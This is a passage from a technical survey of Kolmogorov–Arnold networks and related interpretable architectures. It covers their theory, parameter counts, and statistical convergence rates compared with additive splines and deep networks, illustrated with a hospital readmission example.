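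Girosi and Poggio (1989), in *Representation Properties of Networks*, concluded that Kolmogorov's theorem is irrelevant to neural networks. Their main objection was that the inner functions are far from smooth, and the theorem fails if they must be smooth. They also objected that the outer functions depend on the target function, so no fixed formula with adjustable parameters covers them all. The lack of smoothness matters especially for splines, which need few coefficients only when the curve has several bounded derivatives.

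In *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, Kůrková (1991) replied that a network only has to approximate its target. Mathematicians usually construct such jagged curves as limits of smooth ones, so stopping the construction early gives a smooth approximation. In her version, each inner curve is a smooth staircase. The flat steps divide the input space into small boxes, and the sum of the staircases sends each box to its own short interval. An outer staircase maps that interval to the target's value at a point in the box. Inputs that fall on a slope between two steps get unreliable values, so she uses at least $2d+1$ shifted copies. At any point, at most $d$ of the $2d+1$ copies can be unreliable, so most are accurate.

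Smooth staircases with finitely many parameters meet both objections, but the network is enormous. For a target with bounded slope, Schmidt-Hieber calculates that an error of order $1/m$ takes $dm(m+1)$ units in the first hidden layer and $m^2(m+1)^d$ in the second. With five inputs and $m=10$, that is 550 and 16,105,100 units, with about 8.9 billion weights between them. Standard approximation methods need on the order of $m^d$ parameters, or 100,000. Kůrková acknowledged that other researchers, including Cybenko (1989), had proved one hidden layer sufficient. Cybenko had also remarked that exact representation was too much to expect of a network. Kůrková defended her direct construction as a way to learn which properties of a target determine how many units are needed to approximate it.

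Schmidt-Hieber found a fix that needs fewer parameters. He writes the interleaved digits in base three but uses only 0 and 2, which leaves gaps between the codes of distant points. The outer function then keeps some of the target's smoothness, and the number of parameters matches the standard $m^d$. But even for a smooth target such as $f(x)=x$, with two inputs, a change of size $h$ in the sum can change the outer function by about $h^{0.32}$, so its slope is unbounded. The representation matches a grid on rough targets but lacks the advantage that splines have on smooth ones.

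The regularity of the outer functions is still an open question. Dzhenzher and Freedman (2025), in *Kolmogorov–Arnold stability*, consider an adversary who distorts the values passed from the inner functions to the outer ones, and find that the representation survives any countable collection of continuous distortions. They can't yet extend this result to continuous groups of distortions, because they don't know whether the outer functions share a common limit on how abruptly they vary.

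### How a KAN works

Liu and colleagues kept Kolmogorov's idea of applying curves to sums, but his construction has a fixed shape, while a KAN may have any number of layers and nodes. Its curves are ordinary splines. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2025) describes the design as "inspired—rather than dictated" by the theorem. The theorem guarantees an exact fit with two layers of curves that may be jagged, so it doesn't guarantee one for a two-layer network whose curves must be smooth.

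Liu and colleagues show the difference with a function of four inputs:

$$\exp\Big(\tfrac12\big[\sin\pi(x_1^2+x_2^2)+\sin\pi(x_3^2+x_4^2)\big]\Big)$$

The target function has three levels of curves: squares, sines and an exponential. A three-layer KAN learned smooth curves from 3,000 examples. A two-layer KAN with nine hidden nodes, the number Kolmogorov's theorem uses for four inputs, learned wildly oscillating curves on some connections and overfitted once its splines had many intervals.

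Their approximation theorem therefore assumes that the target is a composition of curves with $k+1$ continuous derivatives, which Kolmogorov's theorem can't guarantee. Under this assumption, a KAN of the same shape, with splines of degree $k$ on $G$ intervals, can bring the error below a constant times $G^{-(k+1)}$. This is the same rate as for a single spline, whatever the number of inputs, although the constant depends on the composition. They call the assumption strong and don't expect the rate to apply to machine learning in general.

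Their running example for the construction is $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$, which they fit to 1,000 noise-free examples with a 2–5–1 network, meaning two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output. Every connection carries the curve

$$\phi(x)=w_b\,\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}+w_s\sum_i c_i\,B_i(x)$$

The fraction is the SiLU, a fixed smooth function that is near 0 for very negative inputs and close to $x$ for large positive ones. The sum is a spline, and $w_b$ and $w_s$ are trainable scales. Training starts with the spline close to zero, so the network initially behaves much like one with fixed nonlinear functions.

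The SiLU term makes training easier. Without it, a second layer applies cubic pieces to cubic pieces and produces polynomials of degree 9, and a third layer raises the degree to 27. Such polynomials are difficult to handle numerically. In a small test, networks with the SiLU term had learned the right curves after ten training steps, while those without it had not.

Splines also need a bounded interval, but the inputs to a hidden curve can drift during training. The software therefore moves the knots to cover the current range. If the knots ran from −1 to 1 and the inputs now run from −3 to 3, the software spreads the same number of intervals over the wider range and fits new coefficients to the old curve by least squares.

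The same least-squares step lets the modeller refine the grid. Training begins with three intervals per curve, and the software periodically replaces each spline with a finer one that starts from the same shape. Starting with 20 intervals can leave training stuck at a poor solution. In the running example, Liu and colleagues refined the grid from 3 to 1,000 intervals. The training error dropped at almost every refinement, but the error on new data fell only until about 50 intervals and then rose. Liu and colleagues had expected it to start rising near 67 intervals, where the network's 15 curves have about as many coefficients as there are examples.

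With 100 examples, the same rule of thumb gives a turning point of about seven intervals, and noise could lower it. Liu and colleagues expect noisy data to hurt KANs more, because KANs fit their training data so closely.

To make the network readable, they retrain it with a penalty on large curves. The size $|\phi|$ of a curve is its average absolute output over the training examples, and $|\Phi|$ is the total size of all the curves in a layer. The training objective becomes

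$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda\sum_{\text{layers}}\Big(|\Phi|-\sum_{\phi}\frac{|\phi|}{|\Phi|}\log\frac{|\phi|}{|\Phi|}\Big)$$

The logarithmic part is an entropy, which is lowest when the total size is concentrated in a few curves. Ten equal curves have an entropy of 2.3, while one active curve and nine flat ones have an entropy of 0. Liu and colleagues added it because penalising size alone did not remove enough curves. In one test with five hidden nodes, all five stayed active at $\lambda=0$, two remained at $\lambda=0.001$ (nearly identical apart from their sign), and one remained at $\lambda=0.1$.

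Pruning then deletes every hidden node whose largest incoming or largest outgoing curve has a size of 0.01 or less. In the running example, this leaves a 2–1–1 network with three curves, which look like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. The user can replace each curve with the formula it resembles, or ask the software to suggest one. For a chosen function $F$, the software finds the values of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ that make $c\,F(ax+b)+d$ fit the curve best. After further training, the network becomes the correct formula, $1.0\,e^{1.0y^2+1.0\sin(3.14x)}$.

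### Counting the coefficients

The 2–5–1 KAN has ten connections into the hidden layer and five out of it, so it has 15 curves, one per connection. Each curve is a cubic spline on five intervals with eight coefficients, which makes 120. The two scales on each connection add 30, for a total of 150 parameters. An MLP of the same shape has 21 parameters, made up of 15 weights and 6 offsets.

| Model | Curves | Spline coefficients | Other parameters | Total |
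|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAN, 2–5–1 | 15 | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| KAN pruned to 2–1–1 | 3 | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| MLP, 2–5–1 | – | – | 21 | 21 |
| MLP, 2–30–1 | – | – | 121 | 121 |

With 100 training examples, the unpruned KAN has more spline coefficients than data points, so the fit depends heavily on the penalty. If pruning succeeds, the resulting network is small enough to read and not much bigger than the MLP of the original shape. But the modeller has to train the large network first and use the same 100 examples to decide which curves to delete.

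### What the original paper claimed

In the first abstract, from 2024, Liu and colleagues claimed that KANs outperform MLPs in both accuracy and interpretability. In a later abstract, they limited the claim to "small-scale AI + Science tasks". The results support the narrower claim. On 15 special functions from mathematics and physics, KANs reached lower errors than MLPs with the same number of parameters. On 27 physics formulas from the Feynman dataset, the two were comparable on average. On handwritten digits, a KAN and an MLP with 100 hidden nodes scored 98.2% and 97.9%, but the KAN took 436 seconds to train, compared with 8 for the MLP.

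The best-known KAN result is on predicting a knot's signature from 17 of its other properties. Researchers at DeepMind had done this with 78% accuracy using an MLP with about 300,000 parameters. A KAN with a single hidden node and about 200 parameters reached 81.6%. Its plots showed at a glance that three of the inputs mattered most, the same three DeepMind had identified with a separate explanation method.

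Turning the knot network into a formula worked less well. The DeepMind team had found a short formula, a fraction built from the three inputs, that is right 83.1% of the time. A KAN trained on those three inputs produced a formula that is 84.0% accurate but has more than twenty fitted constants inside nested exponentials, sines and tangents. A simpler KAN gave a shorter formula with only 62.6% accuracy. Liu and colleagues got close to the human formula only after setting the software to look for a ratio of polynomials. On GEOBENCH, a benchmark for recovering formulas from data, KANs ranked second to last.

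A small KAN can also be hard to interpret because it is so compact. For the relativistic sum of two velocities, $(u+v)/(1+uv)$, Liu and colleagues built a five-layer KAN by hand, but pruning produced one with only two layers. They later explained the shorter version with an identity that rewrites the formula using a sum of inverse hyperbolic tangents. A physicist may recognise the identity in the plots, but a reader who doesn't know it sees only unfamiliar curves.

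A commenter on the forum LessWrong, wecacuee, who had reviewed the paper, called it good but "more hype than substance". The commenter objected that the paper makes almost no use of Kolmogorov's theorem, that MLPs can also learn their nonlinear functions, and that KANs are just MLPs that use splines for these functions. The commenter also denied that KANs avoid the growing difficulty of problems with more inputs, and said that if they did, MLPs would too.

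The objection that KANs are MLPs is mathematically correct. Without the SiLU term, the network computes eight bumps for each of the two inputs, which gives 16 numbers, and takes five weighted sums of them. It then computes eight bumps for each sum, which gives 40 numbers, and takes one more weighted sum to get the output. This is an MLP-like network with $16\times5+40=120$ weights and the bumps as its fixed nonlinear functions. Liu and colleagues concede that one can rewrite either kind of network as the other. The curves can still be plotted after the rewriting, because each group of eight weights still defines one curve.

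The point about the number of inputs is also largely right, because the dimension-free rate depends on the target being a composition of smooth curves. When the target is such a composition, a KAN can represent it directly.

### A universality theorem for a related network

Liu and colleagues' theorem covers only targets that have the right structure. Kratsios and Furuya (2025), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, drop that assumption. They prove that a network of depth at most $d+1$ can approximate any target in a Besov space to within any error $\varepsilon$. These spaces classify functions by a smoothness $s$, which need not be a whole number, and allow some isolated rough spots. The network's size grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, with a smaller exponent for smoother targets.

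The error in this theorem includes derivatives up to any order below $s$, which matters to anyone interpreting a curve's slope. A network could closely match the values of a risk curve and still wiggle around it, so that risk appeared to fall with blood pressure where it actually rises. When the error also covers the slope, this can't happen wherever the true slope is larger than the guaranteed error.

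But the network in the theorem is not the KAN with a curve on every connection. A layer of their Res-KAN computes

$$\sigma_\beta(Ax+b)+Gx$$

where the matrix $A$ mixes the inputs, $\sigma_\beta$ applies a learned spline to each mixture, and $Gx$ passes a rescaled copy of the inputs to the next layer. A doctor could plot each learned spline, but even in the first layer its horizontal axis would be a weighted sum of all five measurements. The proof of universality therefore covers a network that is harder to read than the original KAN.

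They add a guarantee about data. For a target of smoothness $\alpha$, the network's average error on new inputs will be within $\varepsilon$ of its error on the training examples if the number of examples is of order

$$\varepsilon^{-2-d/\alpha}\big(\ln\tfrac1\varepsilon\big)^2$$

plus a term for the allowed probability of failure. The abstract calls this estimate dimension-free, but the exponent contains $d$. Leaving aside the logarithm, halving $\varepsilon$ takes 128 times as many examples for ten inputs and $\alpha=2$, and about 4.3 times as many for $\alpha=100$. The dimension fades only for extremely smooth targets. The theorem also assumes data without noise, which no hospital has.

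### Other designs with the same aim

Several other designs try to combine universality with readable parts. Fakhoury, Fakhoury and Speleers (2022), in *ExSpliNet*, published one two years before the KAN. Their model adds up curves of single inputs to form $L$ sums, and passes those to a spline surface in $L$ variables. Hägg, Kohn and colleagues (2026), in *Sprecher Networks*, start from a 1965 version of Kolmogorov's theorem by David Sprecher, which needs only one inner and one outer function:

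$$f(x)=\sum_{q=0}^{2d}\Phi\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{d}\lambda_p\,\varphi(x_p+\eta q)+q\Big)$$

They make $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ into splines and stack several such blocks.

Two more designs don't use splines. Puri, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2025), in *CoFrNets*, build networks from continued fractions, $a_0+1/(a_1+1/(a_2+\dots))$, in which each $a_k$ is a weighted sum of the inputs. They call one such fraction a ladder. Jayadeva and Aswani (2026), in *All you need is SAMPAT*, put a layer of logarithms before a layer of exponentials, so that the output is a sum of products of powers:

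$$\sum_k w_k\prod_i\Big(\sum_j u_{ij}x_j\Big)^{v_{ki}}$$

| Design | What a person can read | Universality |
|---|---|---|
| ExSpliNet | Curves of single inputs, plus surfaces over sums if $L\le2$ | Proved for $L=1$ and $L=d$ |
| Sprecher network | Two curves per block, shared by all inputs | Proved for one block, open for deeper networks of fixed size |
| CoFrNet, one ladder per input | One curve per input | No, since it is additive |
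| CoFrNet, full ladders | Coefficients of a power series | Proved |
| SAMPAT | One formula | Argued from the universality of polynomials |

CoFrNets show the conflict most clearly, since the variant that a person can plot is not universal. The full version is universal but has no plots, so Puri and colleagues read it by expanding it into a power series, whose coefficients show the effects of single inputs and of interactions. But for five inputs, each with powers up to three, the series has 1,024 coefficients. A third variant combines single-input ladders with full ladders of increasing depth, each of which captures interactions of order up to its depth. This variant resembles a functional ANOVA decomposition cut off at a chosen order.

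In ExSpliNet, the modeller can choose a point between the two extremes by setting $L$. With eight coefficients per axis, five inputs and $L=2$, one surface and its curves take 144 coefficients, and a person can plot the surface and every curve. At $L=5$, where universality follows from ordinary spline theory, the surface alone takes 32,768. At $L=1$, the proof of universality relies on Kolmogorov's theorem. Eleven outer curves and their inner curves would take only 528 coefficients, but the theorem allows curves that are far too jagged to represent with eight coefficients each.

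Sprecher networks are by far the smallest at large widths. In a memory test with hidden layers of 16,384 nodes, Hägg and colleagues count 49,228 parameters for a Sprecher network, 538 million for an MLP and 2.7 billion for a KAN. Most of the saving comes from giving each input one weight that all the nodes in the next layer share, whereas an MLP has a separate weight for every connection. Each block also applies the same inner curve to all its inputs and their shifted copies, so a plot of that curve can't show the effect of a single input such as age or blood pressure.

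SAMPAT replaces plots with a formula, which may or may not be easier to read. On a four-input test function whose formula fits on one line, SAMPAT had a lower error than a conventional network and used 161 parameters, compared with the network's 1,110. A formula with 161 parameters is still much longer than the one that generated the data. Jayadeva and Aswani also report classification results on small benchmark data sets as illustrations, with little or no tuning.

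### Why universality settles little

A universality theorem doesn't give the model size needed. Liu and colleagues point out that the classical theorem for MLPs puts no bound on the number of units, which in some cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Pinkus's survey of the mathematics of MLPs treats universality and the rate of approximation as separate questions. Puri and colleagues note that training may not be able to search a class of models effectively, even if the class can represent many functions.

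Like all these networks, a lookup table with enough entries can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Suppose the hospital divides the range of each of its five measurements into ten intervals and stores one prediction for each of the resulting 100,000 boxes. Anyone could read any entry, but 100 patients would leave at least 99,900 boxes empty, and a doctor who wanted to know how blood pressure affects readmission would have to compare thousands of entries.

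## Statistical theory: how much data each kind of model needs

A lookup table does not work for the hospital because each of its 100,000 boxes needs its own patients. Statisticians study the same problem for every kind of model by working out how fast the prediction error falls as the number of examples $n$ grows. This rate depends mostly on what the modeller assumes about the true function, and less on whether the model is a sum of splines or a deep network.

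### How many knots noisy data can support

Suppose the hospital fits one curve with $k$ knots to $n$ noisy outcomes by least squares. Error here means the average squared distance between the fitted curve and the true one. If the true curve has smoothness $r$, the best spline misses it by about $k^{-r}$, so the approximation error is about $k^{-2r}$. The estimation error is proportional to the number of coefficients divided by $n$, or about $k/n$. Leaving out constants,

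$$\text{error}\approx k^{-2r}+\frac{k}{n}$$

More knots lower the approximation error and raise the estimation error. The sum is close to its minimum when the two are equal, which gives

$$k\approx n^{1/(2r+1)},\qquad \text{error}\approx n^{-2r/(2r+1)}$$

For $r=2$ the error is about $n^{-4/5}$. With 100 times as many examples, the modeller should use about 2.5 times as many knots, and the error falls by a factor of about 40. For $r=4$ the exponent improves to 8/9. As $r$ grows, the exponent approaches but never reaches 1, the exponent for a correct formula with a fixed number of coefficients.

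For the sine wave $\sin(2\pi x)$, we can calculate the balance between approximation error and estimation error using actual constants. Suppose we have 100 examples with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The Hall–Meyer bound gives an upper limit on the approximation error, and the estimation error is the noise variance times the number of coefficients, divided by 100.

| Intervals | Coefficients | Approximation error, at most | Estimation error | Total, at most |
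|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 0.0063 | 0.0007 | 0.0070 |
| 7 | 10 | 0.00007 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 |
| 20 | 23 | 0.00000002 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 |

Seven intervals give the lowest total error. Using 20 makes the approximation almost perfect but doubles the total error. Even with 10,000 examples, the best number is only 11. Small samples therefore do little harm when estimating a smooth curve of one input, because such a curve needs few coefficients.

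Stone (1982) proved in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* that no method can improve on this exponent for all curves of smoothness $r$. His theorem also covers derivatives, which are harder to estimate. With $r=2$, halving the typical error in a curve's height takes about 5.7 times as much data, while halving the error in its slope takes 32 times as much. Estimating how steeply risk rises with blood pressure therefore requires data from far more patients than estimating the risk itself.

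### A hundred examples or four hundred thousand

The same balance works for a grid over $d$ inputs. With $k$ knots per axis, the grid has about $k^d$ coefficients, so the estimation error becomes $k^d/n$ and the best total is about

$$n^{-2r/(2r+d)}$$

Stone's theorem shows that this exponent is the best any method, including a deep network, can achieve when the modeller assumes only smoothness. *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) notes that least-squares networks with a suitable design reach Stone's rate on such functions but, like other methods, converge more slowly as the number of inputs grows.

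Three years later, Stone (1985) showed in *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models* that additive models avoid the limit. Their spline estimates converge at the one-input rate, $n^{-2r/(2r+1)}$, however many inputs there are. If the true function isn't additive, the estimates converge to its closest additive approximation at the same rate. The result applies to the individual curves, which a doctor reads as plots, as well as to their sum.

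With $r=2$, ten inputs and 100 examples, the additive model's error is about $100^{-4/5}$, or 0.025. Without structure, the error is $n^{-2/7}$, which falls to 0.025 only at $n=100^{2.8}$, or about 400,000 examples. At these sample sizes, both models use about 2.5 knots per axis, but the unstructured model's grid has $2.5^{10}$ coefficients to estimate, or roughly 10,000.

Stone, Hansen and colleagues (1997), in *Polynomial splines and their tensor products in extended linear modeling*, cover the cases in between, using splines for single-input effects and products of splines for whichever interactions the modeller includes. With about $k$ coefficients per single-input spline, a two-way interaction needs about $k^2$ and a three-way interaction about $k^3$. The same balance between approximation error and variance then gives their convergence rates.

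| Assumption about a ten-input function | Error | Error at 100 examples | Examples for an error of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | $n^{-4/5}$ | 0.025 | 100 |
| Pairs at most | $n^{-2/3}$ | 0.046 | 250 |
| Three-way terms at most | $n^{-4/7}$ | 0.072 | 630 |
| Smoothness only | $n^{-2/7}$ | 0.27 | 400,000 |

By this reckoning pair terms are cheap, and nearly all of the cost comes from allowing all ten inputs to interact at once.

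Constants can change these figures a great deal. The additive model has ten curves to estimate, and if each input also contributes its own approximation error to both models, the 400,000 falls to 40,000. Counting spline coefficients raises the figure instead. Even with no knots inside the range, a cubic grid over ten inputs has $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ coefficients, whereas the additive model has 31. At 100 examples the additive model's estimation error is 0.31 times the noise variance, and the grid needs 3.4 million examples to match that. The pair terms also need more data than they appear to, since ten inputs have 45 pairs.

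### KANs reach the one-input rate on KAN-shaped targets

An additive model gets its speed by ruling out interactions. Liu, Chatzi and Lai, in a paper of 2025 that they revised in 2026, proved that a KAN can have nearly the same speed on some targets that do contain interactions. They assume that the true function is a sum of $Q$ units, each a curve applied to a sum of curves:

$$f(x)=\sum_{q=1}^{Q}g_q\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d}\psi_{qj}(x_j)\Big)$$

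A unit may also multiply its inner curves instead of adding them. If all the curves have smoothness $r$, the KAN that fits the training data best has an average error of at most

$$C\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{2r/(2r+1)}$$

They also prove that no method can achieve a faster rate than $n^{-2r/(2r+1)}$ on these targets, so the KAN's rate is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Horowitz and Mammen had established the one-input rate in 2007 for a single unit with an unknown outer curve.

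The number of inputs drops out of the exponent because the KAN learns only curves. A KAN with $Q$ units has $Q(d+1)$ curves, so doubling the number of knots in each curve roughly doubles the number of coefficients, whatever $d$ is. If the outer curve's slope is at most $L$, an error of $\delta$ in the inner sum becomes an error of at most $L\delta$ in the output. The outer spline adds its own approximation error, and both errors shrink like $k^{-r}$.

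The logarithm in the KAN bound comes from applying one spline to the output of another. With fixed knots, an additive model is linear in its coefficients, so its estimation error has an exact formula. The formula fails for KANs because a spline applied to a spline is not a spline on fixed knots. Liu, Chatzi and Lai instead choose a finite set of functions such that every KAN in the class is close to one of them, and bound the error for the whole set at once. This adds a factor that grows with $\log n$ and is about 3.4 at $n=100$ and $r=2$. If the modeller fixes the outer curves as straight lines, the KAN becomes an additive model and the logarithm disappears. Liu, Chatzi and Lai don't know whether a better proof would remove it in general.

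The constant $C$ can matter more. For units that multiply, it contains the factor $M^{2(d-1)}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $M$ is a bound on the size of the fitted inner curves (the factor is 1 if $M$ is below 1). The guarantee therefore still depends on the number of inputs, even though the exponent in the convergence rate does not. With ten inputs and $M=2$, the factor is 262,144.

Liu, Chatzi and Lai stress that the convergence rate is free of the dimension because of the assumed structure of the target, not because of the KAN architecture. On functions that are merely smooth, a KAN is subject to Stone's limit like any other method. Kolmogorov's theorem doesn't lift that limit, because its curves are jagged and the dimension-free rate requires smooth curves whose size and derivatives stay below fixed bounds. Without those bounds, the worst-case error is infinite for every sample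 size. When Kratsios and Furuya dropped the assumption of a composite target, the number of inputs reappeared in the exponent of their sample-size bound.

The theorem also assumes that the noise in one example is independent of the noise in the others. If a faulty clock adds the same error to every patient's length of stay, the model learns the true function plus that error, and adding more patients doesn't remove it, even though each patient's error can look well behaved on its own. Data from a single hospital can easily violate this assumption. The theorem's rate applies to the KAN's predictions, and its individual curves may not converge even when the predictions do.

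### Deep networks on layered targets

Theorists have proved similar results for ordinary deep networks. Bauer and Kohler (2019), in *On deep learning as a remedy for the curse of dimensionality*, showed that least-squares networks avoid the effect of dimension if the target is smooth and has a suitable structure. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, gave a general version. The target is a chain of functions,

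$$f=g_q\circ g_{q-1}\circ\dots\circ g_0$$

in which each component at step $i$ depends on at most $t_i$ numbers from the step before and has smoothness $\beta_i$. Suitable networks then reach the error

$$\max_i\; n^{-2\beta_i^*/(2\beta_i^*+t_i)}$$

multiplied by $\log^3 n$. The slowest step sets the rate, and no method can do better than this maximum, apart from the logarithms, as long as no step depends on more numbers than the earlier steps had.

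Here $\beta_i^*$ is the effective smoothness of step $i$, which accounts for how later steps can magnify its errors. It equals $\beta_i$ unless a later function has smoothness below 1. The square root, for example, has smoothness 1/2 near zero, where it turns an error of 0.0001 into 0.01. It therefore halves the effective smoothness of any step that feeds into it.

Suppose readmission risk depends on a kidney index, computed from two laboratory values, and a heart index, computed from age and blood pressure. The two index functions and the function that combines them each take two inputs. If all three have smoothness 2, the network's error is about $n^{-2/3}$, while a method that assumes only smoothness in the four original inputs has an error of about $n^{-1/2}$. An additive model with pair terms can represent each index but not a general function of both, since that is a four-way interaction.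 The best theoretical argument for deep networks over additive models is that the network reaches the faster rate even when nobody specifies which measurements form each index.

Additive targets are a special case. In the first step, each component is a curve of one input, so $t_0=1$. The second step adds all $d$ curves, which doesn't slow the rate because addition is infinitely smooth. On an additive target, a network therefore achieves the same rate as an additive model, up to logarithmic factors.

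Schmidt-Hieber also proved that some classical methods can't exploit hidden structure. He considered wavelets, which are localised waves arranged on a grid over the inputs, and targets of the form $h(x_1+\dots+x_d)$, like a threshold in the sum of blood pressure and age. For ten inputs and an outer curve $h$ of smoothness 1, the error of wavelets can't shrink faster than $n^{-1/6}$, while that of networks shrinks as $n^{-2/3}$ up to logarithms. Ignoring constants and logarithms, wavelets would need 100 million examples to match a network with 100. Networks don't have this advantage over every readable model, because a one-unit KAN represents the target exactly, with straight lines as its inner curves.

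Schmidt-Hieber's theorem applies only to sparse networks, in which most weights are zero. Kohler and Langer removed this condition in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected very deep neural network* (2019). *Analysis of the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network* (2020) extends the result to smooth activation functions and a fixed number of layers.

None of these theorems gives a useful guarantee at 100 examples. At that sample size, the factor $\log^3 n$ is about 98, and the factor $\log^6 n$ in Kohler and Langer's bound is about 9,500. Multiplying the additive error of 0.025 by 98 gives 2.5, which is useless for a target with variance 1. Schmidt-Hieber thinks the logarithms are probably an artefact of the proof, so real networks may do much better. But he also notes that deep learning is known to outperform other methods only with large samples, and suggests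 that large constants may "spoil the results for small samples". His network is also an odd choice for a small hospital, because for an additive target with ten inputs and $r=2$, his depth condition requires at least 62 hidden layers at $n=100$.

### Uneven targets

The rates so far assume that the target is equally smooth everywhere, which is false for a target that jumps at a threshold. For a step from 0 to 1 midway between two knots, fitting a constant on each of $k$ equal intervals gives an approximation error of $1/(4k)$. With a noise variance of 1, the estimation error is $k/n$, so the total error is smallest at $k=\sqrt n/2$, where it equals $1/\sqrt n$. With 100 examples, that means 5 intervals and an error of 0.1.

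This slow rate affects all linear estimators, whose predictions are weighted sums of the observed outcomes, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Examples include least squares with fixed knots and smoothing splines with a fixed penalty. *Adaptivity of deep ReLU network for learning in Besov and mixed smooth Besov spaces* (Suzuki, 2018) compares linear estimators with deep networks on functions that may be rough in a few places. One class contains curves of one input that can rise arbitrarily steeply, as long as their total movement up and down is limited. No linear estimator can beat $n^{-1/2}$ on this class, by an earlier theorem that Suzuki cites, but deep networks reach $n^{-2/3}$, up to a factor of $\log^2 n$.

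Without the logarithmic factors, an error of 0.01 would take 1,000 examples with a network and 10,000 with a linear estimator. With them, the network's bound drops below the linear estimator's $n^{-1/2}$ only at around $10^{20}$ examples. Suzuki says a different construction could remove one logarithmic factor, which would lower that number to about 24 million. The theorem establishes that networks adapt to uneven targets and linear methods don't, but it can't establish that this difference matters with the amount of data a hospital has.

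Networks are not the only models with this adaptivity. Suzuki's proof builds B-spline bumps of various widths out of ReLU units and uses narrow bumps only where the target function requires them, so the network in his theorem is in effect a spline with adaptive resolution. He notes that shrinkage estimators, an older method, also reach the best rate on many of the classes of one-input functions. An additive model whose knot positions depend on the data is also not a linear estimator, so Suzuki's lower bound for linear estimators doesn't apply to it.

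Suzuki also proves a result for many inputs under an assumption much weaker than additivity, which allows interactions of every order but requires bounded mixed derivatives, such as the one that differentiates twice in $x_1$ and twice in $x_2$. The error then has the same power of $n$ as for one input, but the power of $\log n$ grows with the number of inputs. For ten inputs and smoothness 2, even the most favourable case has a factor of $(\log n)^{7.2}$, which is about 60,000 at $n=100$, in addition to the usual $\log^2 n$. A lower bound shows that no estimator can avoid a factor of this kind on some of these function classes.

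### What the modeller must choose beforehand

All the fast rates rest on assumptions, and the modeller has to build some of them into the model before fitting it.

| Model | Fixed beforehand | Left to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Additive splines | That effects add up | The curves and the number of knots |
| Additive splines with pairs | Which pairs to include, unless a search picks them | The curves, surfaces and number of knots |
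| KAN | Number of units, limits on the curves | Inner and outer curves, number of knots, whether a unit adds or multiplies |
| Deep network | Depth and number of nonzero weights | Which inputs combine, in what order and how |

Nobody knows the smoothness $r$ of a real risk curve, but a modeller who uses splines doesn't need to know it. Liu, Chatzi and Lai fit KANs with 1, 2, 4, 8 and more knots, and pick the one that minimises training error plus a penalty proportional to the number of coefficients times $\log n/n$. The same procedure reaches the right rate for every whole-number $r$ up to the order of the spline, which is 4 for cubics. The penalty contains the noise variance, which the modeller has to estimate. Cross-validation avoids that estimate, but their theorem doesn't cover cross-validation.

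For networks, Schmidt-Hieber's theorem requires the modeller to know less about the target's structure but more about its smoothness. Choosing the depth requires only upper limits on the smoothness and on the number of inputs per step, and any sufficiently large width works. But the number of nonzero weights must be of order $n\log n$ times the error rate, so the modeller must know in advance how hard the target is to estimate. Schmidt-Hieber thought a penalty on the number of nonzero weights might remove this requirement, and he left the more practical question of weight decay to future work.

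A network must also come close to the lowest possible training error. Schmidt-Hieber proved that if it falls well short, its prediction error is at least proportional to the shortfall. For additive least squares, a computer finds the exact minimum by solving linear equations. Networks and KANs have no comparable guarantee, because gradient descent can stop at a poor solution. Suzuki calls his result an "ideal" bound for this reason. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* (2025) studies networks trained by gradient descent, and lists the results of Bauer and Kohler and of Schmidt-Hieber among those for least squares.

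### The cost of a false structure

A modeller who assumes additivity may be wrong. Consider the target

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$$

with both inputs independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Each single-input term has a variance of 1/3 and the product has a variance of 1/9, for a total of 7/9. An additive model can capture everything except the product, so it misses 1/7 of the variance however much data it has.

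Now fit this target with cubic splines on four intervals, which have seven coefficients per axis. The additive model has 13 coefficients once the two curves share a constant, and a full grid has $7\times7=49$. The grid contains the target exactly. With a noise variance of 1, the errors at the observed inputs are about

$$\text{additive: }\frac19+\frac{13}{n}\qquad\qquad\text{grid: }\frac{49}{n}$$

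| Examples | Additive model | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 324 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.005 |

The additive model predicts better up to 324 examples, even though its assumption is false and the grid's is true. At 100 examples, its error is half the grid's. The formulas leave out details that shift this crossover. The missed interaction acts as extra noise for the additive model, which lowers the crossover to about 311, but the grid's error at new inputs is somewhat above $49/n$, which raises the crossover.

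The crossover comes at $324\,\sigma^2/c^2$ examples, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $c$ is the coefficient of the product, which sets the strength of the interaction. Halving $c$ raises the crossover to about 1,300 examples. At a tenth of the original strength, the additive model is more accurate up to 32,400 examples, but the interaction it misses accounts for only about 0.17% of the variance, so the choice of model hardly matters.

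Including an interaction takes more data when we don't know which inputs interact. Ten inputs form 45 possible pairs, each with 36 extra coefficients. If only one pair has a real interaction of the size above, a model with all 45 pair terms beats the additive model only beyond 14,580 examples. A search that finds the right pair lowers this threshold towards 324 examples, but with few examples the search may pick the wrong one.

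The formula $a+bx_1+cx_2+dx_1x_2$ is better than either model, with four coefficients and an error of $4/n$, or 0.04 at 100 examples. It is also easier to read than the 49-coefficient grid. The grid does worse at small samples because it uses coefficients to fit bends that the target doesn't have, and a penalty on bending would effectively remove many of them. The example therefore shows the effect of the number of free coefficients more than the effect of readability itself.

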